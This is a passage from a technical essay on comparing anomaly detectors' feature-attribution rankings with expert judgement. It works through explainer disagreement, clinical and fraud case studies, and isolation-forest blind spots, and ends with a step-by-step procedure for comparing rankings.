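| Free T4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When the laboratory runs three assays of the test that the expert considers most important, each assay ranks below free T4. The test has dropped down the list only because the laboratory repeated it. In this case, adding the three assays' scores together restores the right order.

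Someone still has to decide which features to group. Caraker and colleagues group features with a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, which is convenient but ignores what the features mean. TSH and free T4 could end up in one group, because in most thyroid disease one is high when the other is low. A doctor would not want a program to merge them, because the second result is used to confirm the first.

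### Different explanations of the same model

Two attribution methods can give conflicting results for the same model. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often encountered such conflicts. The team then applied six methods to the same supervised models and the same cases, so differences between models could not explain any conflicts.

For one neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods each had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. On images, the correlation between methods depended heavily on the size of the units they ranked. KernelSHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, had a correlation of 0.90 when they ranked regions of an image. Two other methods that ranked individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

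Part of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. In the tests on tabular data, plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs. Gradients multiplied by the input agreed well with integrated gradients, which add up gradients between a reference case and the actual one. Agreement between these two groups was poor. For example, if a score is 10a + b, with a = 0.1 and b = 5, the gradients are 10 and 1, so a ranks first. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 1 and 5, so b ranks first. Plain gradients rank features by how much the score would change if each moved by one unit, while gradients multiplied by the input rank them by how much each contributed to the present score. An expert could reasonably rank features on either basis.

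Practitioners seldom resolved disagreements between explanations by asking what each method measures. When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way to choose.

Sampling adds some noise to the feature ranking even with a single method. Caraker and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one neural network, changing only the background cases. With 50 background cases, 11% of feature pairs were unstable, and with 200 the share fell to 4%. When they trained 20 different networks, 87% of pairs were unstable, so in this test retraining affected the ranking far more than sampling did.

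### Separating the explainer from the model

The two sources of disagreement can be compared in a study of hospital records. In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) trained supervised models to predict which adult inpatients would deteriorate within eight hours. They applied SHAP and Deep Taylor decomposition to a neural network, and SHAP to gradient-boosted trees. The hospital's system had recorded which measurement triggered each alarm, so they could check whether the top-ranked feature matched that measurement.

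| Model | Explainer | Top feature matched the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Deep Taylor decomposition | 73% |
| Neural network | SHAP | 69% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | SHAP | 48% |

Changing the explainer made a difference of 4 points, while changing the model made a difference of 21. The trees often relied on how long the patient had been in hospital, which can't trigger an alarm. When the team excluded cases with an administrative feature at the top, all three figures rose to between 75% and 80%. The rise was largely arithmetic, because every excluded case had counted as a mismatch. The trees had many more of these cases (37%) than the network (13% with SHAP and 3% with Deep Taylor decomposition). Length of stay may have been a faithful explanation of the trees' output, and a hospital would want to know that the trees relied on it.

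Agreement also fell quickly after the top feature. The methods chose the same top feature for 84% of correctly predicted deteriorations, the same top two in either order for 20%, and the same top three for less than 3%. In a second task, predicting which children would return to hospital within 30 days, they agreed on the top feature in 55% of cases and on the top two in less than 1%. These figures pool explainers and models, so they don't show which caused the disagreement.

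Some of these differences may not matter to a doctor. The clinician who worked with Brankovic and colleagues advised against measuring whether features held exactly the same rank, because vital signs depend on one another. For example, falling oxygen saturation and a rising oxygen flow rate can indicate the same deterioration.

*Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, compared top-five feature lists with predictors of readmission that senior health administrators had suggested. The list from a regression's coefficients contained one of the suggested predictors, and the list from Deep Taylor decomposition of a neural network contained three. The two lists came from different models as well as different explanation methods. A regression's coefficients are part of the model itself, so its poor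 match may only mean that it used different information from the network.

### Two detectors and one transaction

Different detectors can also produce very different feature rankings under the same explainer. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021) used SHAP to explain why an isolation forest and an autoencoder had flagged the same fraudulent card payment. The two detectors' top ten lists had only five features in common. With 24 features to choose from, two random lists of ten would share 4.2 on average.

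This comparison covers a single transaction, so it is little more than an illustration. Neither detector was good at finding fraud, with AUCs of 0.55 for the isolation forest and 0.62 for the autoencoder, so the features they ranked highly may have had little to do with fraud. The team also treated the global weights of a logistic regression as the correct ranking. Each detector's list shared four features with the regression's top ten, again about what chance would give. The regression is a poor standard, however, because its own AUC was only 0.53.

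The rankings also depended on the background cases, which SHAP uses as its reference for what is normal. Changing these cases left the isolation forest's top features mostly the same but altered their order, while the autoencoder's ranking changed less.

### Built-in and post-hoc rankings

Some detectors rank features themselves, so they seem not to need a separate explainer. One example is Time-Conditioned Contraction Matching (TCCM), the detector in the Leiden thesis. Its network f learns from normal cases to map an input z to −z, the step that would take the case back to the origin. The anomaly score is the length of the vector f(z) + z, which is close to zero if the network has learned this mapping for cases like z. The absolute value of each component of that vector is the corresponding feature's importance.

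Szekeres-Kovács compared this built-in ranking with SHAP applied to the same detector, and with SHAP applied to a different detector. The measure was rank-biased overlap, which averages the overlap between the two lists at every depth from 1 to 10 and gives more weight to the top:

0.1 × Σ 0.9^(d − 1) × (share of the top d features in common).

The thesis treats 1 as perfect agreement, but identical lists score only 0.65 because the sum stops at depth 10. The last column shows the average score for two random orders, calculated from the number of features.

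| Data | Features | SHAP, same detector | SHAP, other detector | Random orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 39 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Forest cover | 10 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Telescope signals | 10 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Network traffic | 290 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

When the task was to find bald people in the photographs, the detector's built-in feature ranking and its SHAP ranking agreed no better than chance. The built-in ranking began with arched eyebrows, a fringe and a blurry picture, while SHAP's began with chubbiness, grey hair and a double chin. The detector's AUC on this task was only 0.64.

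The network data had the second-lowest overlap, after the photographs, but by far the clearest agreement compared with chance. The thesis gave rank 11 to any feature missing from one of the two top tens, which lowers the Spearman correlation whenever the lists differ. The correlation of −0.13 it reports for the network data therefore does not contradict this agreement. Two lists with no features in common would get −0.86, so the significant negative correlation on the photographs does not mean that one method reversed the other's order.

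Surprisingly, the built-in ranking matched SHAP better on another detector than on its own in the network data. But the second comparison covered only 100 anomalies instead of 22,215 and limited SHAP to 50 evaluations per case instead of 500. Fifty evaluations are very few for estimating the contributions of 290 features.

An autoencoder's reconstruction errors divide its anomaly score exactly among the features, but Antwarg and colleagues showed that these errors can appear in a feature nobody had changed. TCCM's built-in scores also divide the anomaly score exactly, and its network calculates each component from all the inputs, so they could have the same problem. The thesis suggests that built-in scores may be more accurate because they come directly from the model, but that doesn't rule out this problem.

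### Blind spots of the isolation forest

An isolation forest's feature ranking can't reflect how far a reading lies outside the range of the training data. Suppose 255 normal machines have pressures between 0 and 10 bar, and a faulty one reaches 30. If the training sample includes the faulty machine, a first cut on pressure has a two-in-three chance of falling between 10 and 30, which isolates that machine immediately. If the sample contains only normal machines, every cut on pressure falls between 0 and 10. A reading of 30 follows the same path as a reading of 11, so both get the same score and the same attributions.

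The effect on a ranking is easy to see with the method that Kartha, Gautrais and Vercruyssen (2021), in *Why Are You Weird?*, proposed. At each split, the feature earns

log₂(parent / child) − 1,

where parent is the number of training cases before the split and child is the number on the flagged case's side. An even split earns 0, and a split that isolates one case out of 256 earns 7. Pressure would often earn the full 7 points at the first cut if the fault were in the training sample. Without it, pressure would usually earn less, because no cut can fall in the gap.

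An isolation forest trained only on healthy people could have the same problem with the thyroid patient. If none of those people was as far as 3 standard deviations from the mean on TSH or 4 on calibration, the forest would have no basis for ranking calibration as more extreme than TSH.

The forest's attributions can still identify which feature is out of range. Kartha and colleagues trained forests on normal cases, raised some features of randomly chosen cases to three times the highest value in the data, and checked whether the attributions shifted to those features. On six data sets, their method did about as well as SHAP and at least as well as Local-DIFFI. The test didn't include cases where every value was normal and only the combination was unusual.

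Such combinations are difficult because an ordinary isolation forest splits the data on one feature at a time. Suppose a machine has two speeds and two sensors, which both read about 2 at low speed and about 8 at high speed. A fault makes the first sensor read 2 and the second 8. An engineer would notice at once that the sensors disagree. In a forest trained on normal data, a split at 5 on the first sensor puts the fault in the low-speed group, where the second sensor never reads above, say, 3. Later splits on the second sensor all fall below 3, so the fault ends up beside an ordinary low-speed case with a slightly high reading.

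If a tree cuts on the second sensor first, the fault falls in the high-speed group instead, and the first sensor's reading looks slightly low. Averaged over many trees, both sensors get modest scores, and a feature that is a little out of range on its own could easily rank above them. The engineer can avoid this by adding the difference between the sensors as a feature. The difference stays near 0 in normal operation and is −6 for the fault, so a single cut can separate the fault from nearly all the normal cases, and the disagreement between the sensors can appear directly in the ranking.

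## What may be concluded from agreement, and what from disagreement?

Disagreement between a detector's feature ranking and an engineer's has at least six possible causes, and no single test separates them all. For example, if an isolation forest misses a conflict between two sensors because of its structure, its ranking won't match the engineer's. A poor attribution method or a badly worded question to the engineer could produce the same mismatch.

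### Finding the cause of a disagreement

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| A spurious feature | Collect the data in a different way | The score changes although the patient or machine has not |
| A detector whose structure misses the right feature | Put the expert's sign into a normal case | The score hardly rises |
| An unfaithful explanation | Give the top-ranked feature a normal value, and try another attribution method | The score hardly falls, or the methods conflict |
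| Redundant features | Retrain with other random seeds, then group the features | Features swap places, but the group keeps its rank |
| An expert answering a different question | Ask the expert again with the case in hand | The expert's ranking moves towards the detector's |
| A real signal that experts had missed | Follow up new cases from elsewhere | The feature still predicts the fault or disease |

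Giving a feature a normal value, or shuffling its values between cases, shows whether the detector depends on that feature, but not whether it should. The thyroid detector depends on both the calibration figure and TSH, although only TSH is a sign of the disease. The hospital could tell them apart by testing the patient again on a day when the calibration figure is average, because the TSH should still be high.

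Existing records can also expose a spurious feature. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for checking text classifiers, selects examples that contain a suspicious cue but whose correct label differs from the one that usually goes with it. If the classifier predicts the cue's usual label more often for these examples than it does when the cue is absent, the method then tests altered texts. The hospital could similarly look at healthy people tested when calibration was four standard deviations from its mean. Their average score would be 16 + 5 = 21, above the alarm threshold of 20. If the other five inputs are independent and normally distributed, the detector would flag about 55% of these people, compared with 0.3% of healthy people overall.

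To test for a blind spot in the delirium study, researchers could add severe agitation to an ordinary day's record and score it again. A forest trained on data without agitation would give the same score as before. They could then train an autoencoder on the same ten days. If adding agitation raised the autoencoder's score, the blind spot would come from the forest's structure rather than the training data.

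It helps to check what an attribution method was supposed to measure before concluding that the method is at fault. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures to a choice that the user left unstated, such as the reference value. A second method is a useful check, but agreement between the two doesn't prove that either is faithful, because they can share a flaw. Changing the feature itself gives better evidence, as Lee showed by replacing the defective areas of photographs.

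When features are redundant, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, so a disagreement between the detector's ranking and the expert's may not be worth explaining. Removing one of the redundant features and retraining will often show whether redundancy caused the disagreement. If the hospital drops one of two identical TSH assays from the Mahalanobis detector, its contribution shifts to the other assay and the total score stays the same.

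An expert may have answered a question that doesn't match what the detector measures. "Which results would lead you to a diagnosis?" and "Which results would be unusual in a healthy person?" can have very different answers. The physicians in the pneumonia study, for example, might have ranked immunodeficiency lower if they had been asked which children their hospital transfers to intensive care within a day. The researcher should ask the expert again without revealing the detector's ranking.

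The hardest causes of disagreement to tell apart are a spurious feature and a real signal that experts had missed, because both change the score and both look wrong to the expert. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, several clinicians commented that the features in the explanations did not seem physiologically plausible. They may have been right, but they may also have missed a real signal, as the Belgian fraud investigators had been unaware of a trend until SHAP pointed to it.

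Testing a model on new patients from the same hospital may not be enough. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and relied strongly on visits by a priest. That feature would probably work for next month's patients too, because staff and families call a priest when they expect a death. It could fail in a hospital with different customs, so the new cases should come from other hospitals.

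### How agreement can mislead

Agreement means little when any ranking would have looked sensible. In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) compared the features that several models relied on with risk factors from the medical literature. On the breast cancer data, the neural network TabNet highlighted the size, shape and texture of cell nuclei, which makes medical sense, but it classified only 43% of the test cases correctly. All 30 inputs were measurements of cell nuclei, so almost any list would have looked reasonable.

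The paper is appropriately cautious about this comparison. It keeps it separate from its measurements of explanation quality and calls it "descriptive face-validity evidence only", meaning that the features look reasonable on the surface. It also states that the study included no clinician review, external validation, causal assessment or subgroup analysis. Several of the medical studies described earlier drew much stronger conclusions from the same kind of evidence.

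Experts who choose a detector's inputs can make it look sensible by leaving out variables that would seem out of place in its explanations. The intensive-care model received many variables without prior selection, so the priest's visits could appear in its explanation. A panel of doctors would probably have left them out. The model might then have relied on other traces of the staff's expectations, such as changes in treatment, and its feature list would have looked entirely medical.

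A medically relevant feature can also contain an artefact. If the hospital removes calibration from the thyroid detector's inputs, the detector's ranking matches the expert's exactly. But suppose the analyser reads every TSH sample one standard deviation too high. A patient whose true standardised value is 2 would then have a recorded value of 3, and TSH would contribute 9 to the score instead of 4. The expert would still approve of a ranking with TSH at the top, so finding the error would require a different check, such as repeating the test on another analyser.

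A global average can hide a subgroup whose ranking is different. Suppose 100 flagged patients all have the same results as the thyroid patient except for calibration, which contributes 16 to the score for five of them and 1 for the rest. Calibration's average contribution is 1.75, so it ranks fourth globally, behind TSH, free T4 and cholesterol, even though it ranks first for those five patients.

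Clustering the local explanations is one way to find such groups. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes Spectral Relevance Analysis, which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can inspect the unusual groups for spurious features. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, found that this method performed poorly when features were complex or some groups were very small. Both the average and the clustering could therefore miss a small subgroup.

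The ranking can also identify the right feature but give the wrong direction for its effect. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, asked three endocrinologists to judge explanations of recommended insulin doses in 40 cases. The endocrinologists did not know which version of the explanation they were seeing.

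| Judgement | Original explanation | With doctors' constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Right feature | 89.8% | 95.0% |
| Right feature and direction | 63.3% | 79.8% |
| Right feature, direction and size | 52.5% | 74.3% |
| Experts' main features found in the top ten | 58.6% | 80.6% |

A study that checked only the features would have reported almost 90% agreement for the original explanations. But in more than a quarter of the items, the feature was relevant and the explanation gave the wrong direction for it.

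The team added the constraints to the regression that calculates the explanation and did not change the model that recommends the doses, so the improvement in the last column is not evidence about that model. One constraint makes the explanation less likely to show that a fall in blood glucose led to a higher insulin dose. If the model did raise the dose for that reason, the constraint would tend to hide a dangerous fault while making the experts happier with the explanation.

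### Do explanations help people judge alerts?

Experts who see a model's ranking before giving their own may adopt its reasons. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) found signs of this in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, which tested whether SHAP helps people tell true alerts from false ones. The alerts came from supervised random forests, and most of the participants were students with some knowledge of machine learning, not professional investigators.

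In the main part of one experiment, 57 people judged predictions about whether pupils would pass mathematics and gave their reasons. For one pupil, 2 of the 20 people who saw no explanation mentioned absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw a SHAP explanation that gave absences a large value. For another pupil, 1 of the 17 people who saw no explanation mentioned higher education, compared with 8 of the 27 who saw one. The explanation seemed to affect people's reasoning for five of the 14 alerts. If a researcher had recorded expert judgement only after showing the explanations, the explanations would have caused some of the agreement.

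Weerts and her co-authors avoided this problem by measuring intuition in a separate round. Twenty students looked at pupils' records and stated whether each feature value raised, lowered or did not affect the likelihood of the predicted outcome. The researchers compared these answers with the SHAP values using a signed rank correlation that gave more weight to both ends of the ranking, where the strongest contributions for and against the prediction lie. A feature with the right importance but the wrong direction therefore counted as a disagreement. Most explanations of correct predictions had a correlation above 0.20, a low threshold for what they count as strong agreement.

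The explanations did not make people noticeably better at judging alerts. In an earlier experiment, 102 students judged ten income predictions, first without SHAP and then with it. Accuracy rose from 59% to 61% (p = 0.35), and a further test indicated that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points. That test treated 978 pairs of answers as independent, but each student supplied about ten, so the uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

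The experiment on pupils also found no significant benefit, but its report of one result looks contradictory. People were less accurate on alerts where SHAP agreed more with human intuition (coefficient −7.17, 95% confidence interval −13.47 to −0.87, p = 0.026). The paper describes this effect as not statistically different from zero, although the interval excludes zero.

The explanation is that the team ran several tests and so lowered its significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, a Bonferroni correction that limits false discoveries. The matching 99.5% interval runs from about −16.2 to 1.9 and does include zero. The conclusion therefore follows from the team's own rule, but the paper should have printed that interval. The result for mental effort does seem to contain a misprint. The paper gives an estimate of −0.94 with an interval from −1.16 to 0.27, which is far from symmetrical. A lower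 limit of −2.16 would fit both the estimate and the reported p-value of 0.129.

The link between agreement and poor judgement is only suggestive, but it is plausible. If a false alert rests on reasons that people find convincing, they are likely to make the same mistake as the model. The estimate, taken literally, implies that an increase of 0.1 in the agreement correlation would roughly halve the odds of a correct answer. However, agreement varied only between alerts, and there were few of them. The link was also not clearly different between people who saw the explanations and people who didn't, so the alerts with high agreement may have been harder to judge.

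Later medical studies also found little benefit from adding an explanation to a prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a heatmap to the prediction raised this to 88.5%, but the increase was not significant.

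Explanations may affect clinicians' confidence more than their accuracy. When eight clinicians chose insulin doses in the study by He and colleagues, their average error was 1.14 units without help, 1.01 with the model's dose, and 0.89 with the dose and an explanation. The difference between the last two errors was not significant. Confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then 8.49 on a ten-point scale. All eight went through the three stages in the same order, so practice may have contributed to these changes.

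For ten cases, the team also gave the clinicians faulty explanations, made by shuffling features and their contributions. The earlier benefits shrank or reversed, particularly for junior doctors. An explanation that people trust can therefore do harm when it is wrong.

### Can explanations reveal a problem nobody suspects?

In most tests of whether attribution can expose a spurious feature, the researchers know what they are looking for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case, where the user doesn't know what might be wrong. They trained image classifiers on X-rays and dog photographs after adding a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class.

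They tested whether each classifier relied on the signal by adding it to pictures from other classes. A classifier counted as faulty if this changed its prediction to the affected class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time. They then compared heatmaps from the faulty and normal classifiers.

Four attribution methods could highlight the tag on hand X-rays when it was present. The faulty model's heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to a heatmap that highlighted only the tag, where 1 means identical. But the normal model's heatmaps still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, even though that model ignored the tag, so the methods often raised false alarms. None reliably revealed that a model relied on the blurred background, and the methods gave no clear warning of the problem when applied to pictures without the tag or stripes.

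Adebayo's team also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. One group was warned about possible spurious signals and the other was not. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
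|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Effect of named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty model. Heatmaps and concepts helped somewhat, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the undecided middle of the scale. Only people who had a warning and could see the effect of named concepts rejected the model. TCAV measures how strongly a concept such as stripes affects the output, so someone must first think of the concept to test.

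Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argued that the similarity scores were hard to interpret. In an artificial test, even heatmaps of pure noise had a similarity of 0.965 to the correct ones. They instead trained a program to tell from an explanation whether the model behind it was faulty, then tested it on 60 models it had not seen. With heatmaps of simple drawn shapes, it was right 72% to 83% of the time, where chance is 50%.

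For pictures from the affected class, the program was right at least 84% of the time even when the artefact was absent. The heatmaps therefore contained useful information that people often could not see. But the program had learned from 70 faulty and 70 normal models with the same type of artefact. A hospital that didn't suspect a problem with its calibration records would have no such examples, so this result only partly answers Adebayo's question.

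In *Feature salience*, the most troubling follow-up, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version of the data, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. The AUC of the classifiers trained on the first version fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated a dog, which shows that they relied on it.

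Five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whenever the watermark was visible, regardless of what the classifier had learned. The watermark's presence in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in its importance. Whether training had linked the watermark to dogs or spread it equally across the classes explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter with no access to the classifier produced similar heatmaps.

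The heatmaps of the horse pictures highlighted the source tag, which is usually taken as evidence that the classifier had learned to use it. Clark and colleagues weakened this reading by using the original study's settings for relevance propagation and finding that a tag would probably have stood out even if the classifier had not learned to use it. The conclusion about the horse classifier still holds because Lapuschkin's team also pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari and saw the output change.

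Other recent results are mixed. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier had learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to the training pictures, so it often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A heatmap of such a sheep can't highlight the missing patch, and the problem can be found only by looking at the training pictures. The explanations in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) did better, with an AUC of 0.92 for locating coughs that had misled a model of emotion in speech. But a model trained on clean recordings also gave a cough some importance, so an explanation of one model could again have caused a false alarm.

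Comparing several models may help. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) ranks the blocks of an image by importance for three models and uses permutation tests to check whether the rankings differ across a whole data set. But *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes finding spurious correlations as a significant challenge for current methods.

Most of this evidence comes from supervised classifiers. Anomaly detectors pose an additional problem, because a tag that never appeared in the training data really is unusual, and a detector is supposed to flag it. An explanation that highlights the tag would then be faithful even though the alarm is useless.

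### Correcting a detector with analyst feedback

Analysts' verdicts on past alarms can be used to correct a detector. Siddiqui, Stokes and colleagues tried this in *Detecting Cyber Attacks Using Anomaly Detection with Explanations and Expert Feedback*, using an isolation forest and two weeks of records from more than two million computers at Microsoft. The forest received 23 counts for every half hour, such as the number of failed logins. A professional security analyst, who had time for about 20 cases a week, saw the most anomalous cases with a list of the features responsible.

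The method gives every split in the forest a weight, and a case's score is the sum of the weights on its path. All weights start at 1, so the score initially equals the ordinary path length. The method lowers the weights on a case's path after the analyst confirms an attack, which makes similar cases look more anomalous, and raises them after a false alarm. The table shows the analyst's verdicts over three rounds of checking, excluding cases the analyst couldn't decide.

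| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 1 | 9 | 20 |
| False alarms | 11 | 4 | 0 |

The seemingly enormous improvement in the third round came from a single type of attack, since all 20 attacks found were repeated attempts to guess the password for remote access to a computer. To find other types, the team started again with the original forest and labelled the known attacks as false alarms. Over the next three rounds, it found only three real attacks among 53 decided cases, but these were of a new type, in which an attacker scans a network for open ports.

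Feedback makes later comparisons harder to interpret. After the third round, the top cases would all involve failed logins and remote connections, and the analyst would naturally consider these the right features. This agreement would partly reflect the analyst's own earlier verdicts, which were given after seeing the forest's explanations. Checking only the top cases would also miss any attacks that the adjusted forest had moved down the list.

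Other methods directly correct the basis for a model's predictions. Some penalise high attributions during training in areas that people have marked as irrelevant. Low attributions in those areas are then no longer independent evidence that the model doesn't use them, because it was trained to produce low attributions there. Delzer and Bender found that the most consistently effective correction was to add altered examples to the training data, which changes what the model can learn. A later attribution check is more informative after this correction than after a penalty on attributions.

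### A procedure for comparing rankings

A comparison is most informative if the researchers make the main decisions before anyone sees the detector's ranking.

1. **Record the experts' judgements first.** Several experts should work separately on the same cases and inputs as the detector. For each case, they rank the features by diagnostic value, state whether each value is too high or too low, and separately mark what would be unusual in a healthy person or machine. They should also name any important information that is missing from the inputs.

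2. **Add decoy features.** These can be random numbers or shuffled copies of real features, along with recorded artefacts such as the analyser's identity. A supervised model can learn to ignore random numbers, but an anomaly detector can't know that they are irrelevant. In the thyroid detector, a standard normal decoy would contribute 1 on average and outrank the patient's heart rate about a third of the time. It would outrank TSH in fewer than 1% of cases. Real features that do no better than the decoys should not count as agreement or disagreement.

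3. **Group correlated features by meaning.** Two TSH assays belong together, but TSH and free T4 should stay separate. Choosing the groups after seeing the results would make it easy to improve the agreement.

4. **Repeat the ranking.** Retrain the detector with at least 20 or so random seeds, and use two attribution methods with the same stated reference value. Report how much the ranking varies, and compare the agreement with that of shuffled rankings. If the detector is already in use, show its own ranking beside the average.

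5. **Compare individual cases before averaging.** Check the direction as well as the order, and look for groups of cases with unusual explanations. A feature that ranks first for only 5% of cases may be the most important finding.

6. **Intervene on the features that matter.** Give the top-ranked feature a plausible normal value and record the change in score, then do the same with a feature chosen at random. Put the experts' main sign into normal cases to look for blind spots. Where possible, change the real measurement as well, for example by using another analyser, microphone or camera. The change of resizing method exposed a weakness in image detectors that their test results had hidden.

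7. **Show the experts the ranking last.** Record any changes of mind separately from the original judgements. If the detector clearly depends on a feature that the experts still reject, test that feature on new cases from another site before calling it either an error or a discovery.

If the detector has already been adjusted using analysts' verdicts, the researchers should also run the same steps on the unadjusted version, with an expert who supplied none of those verdicts.
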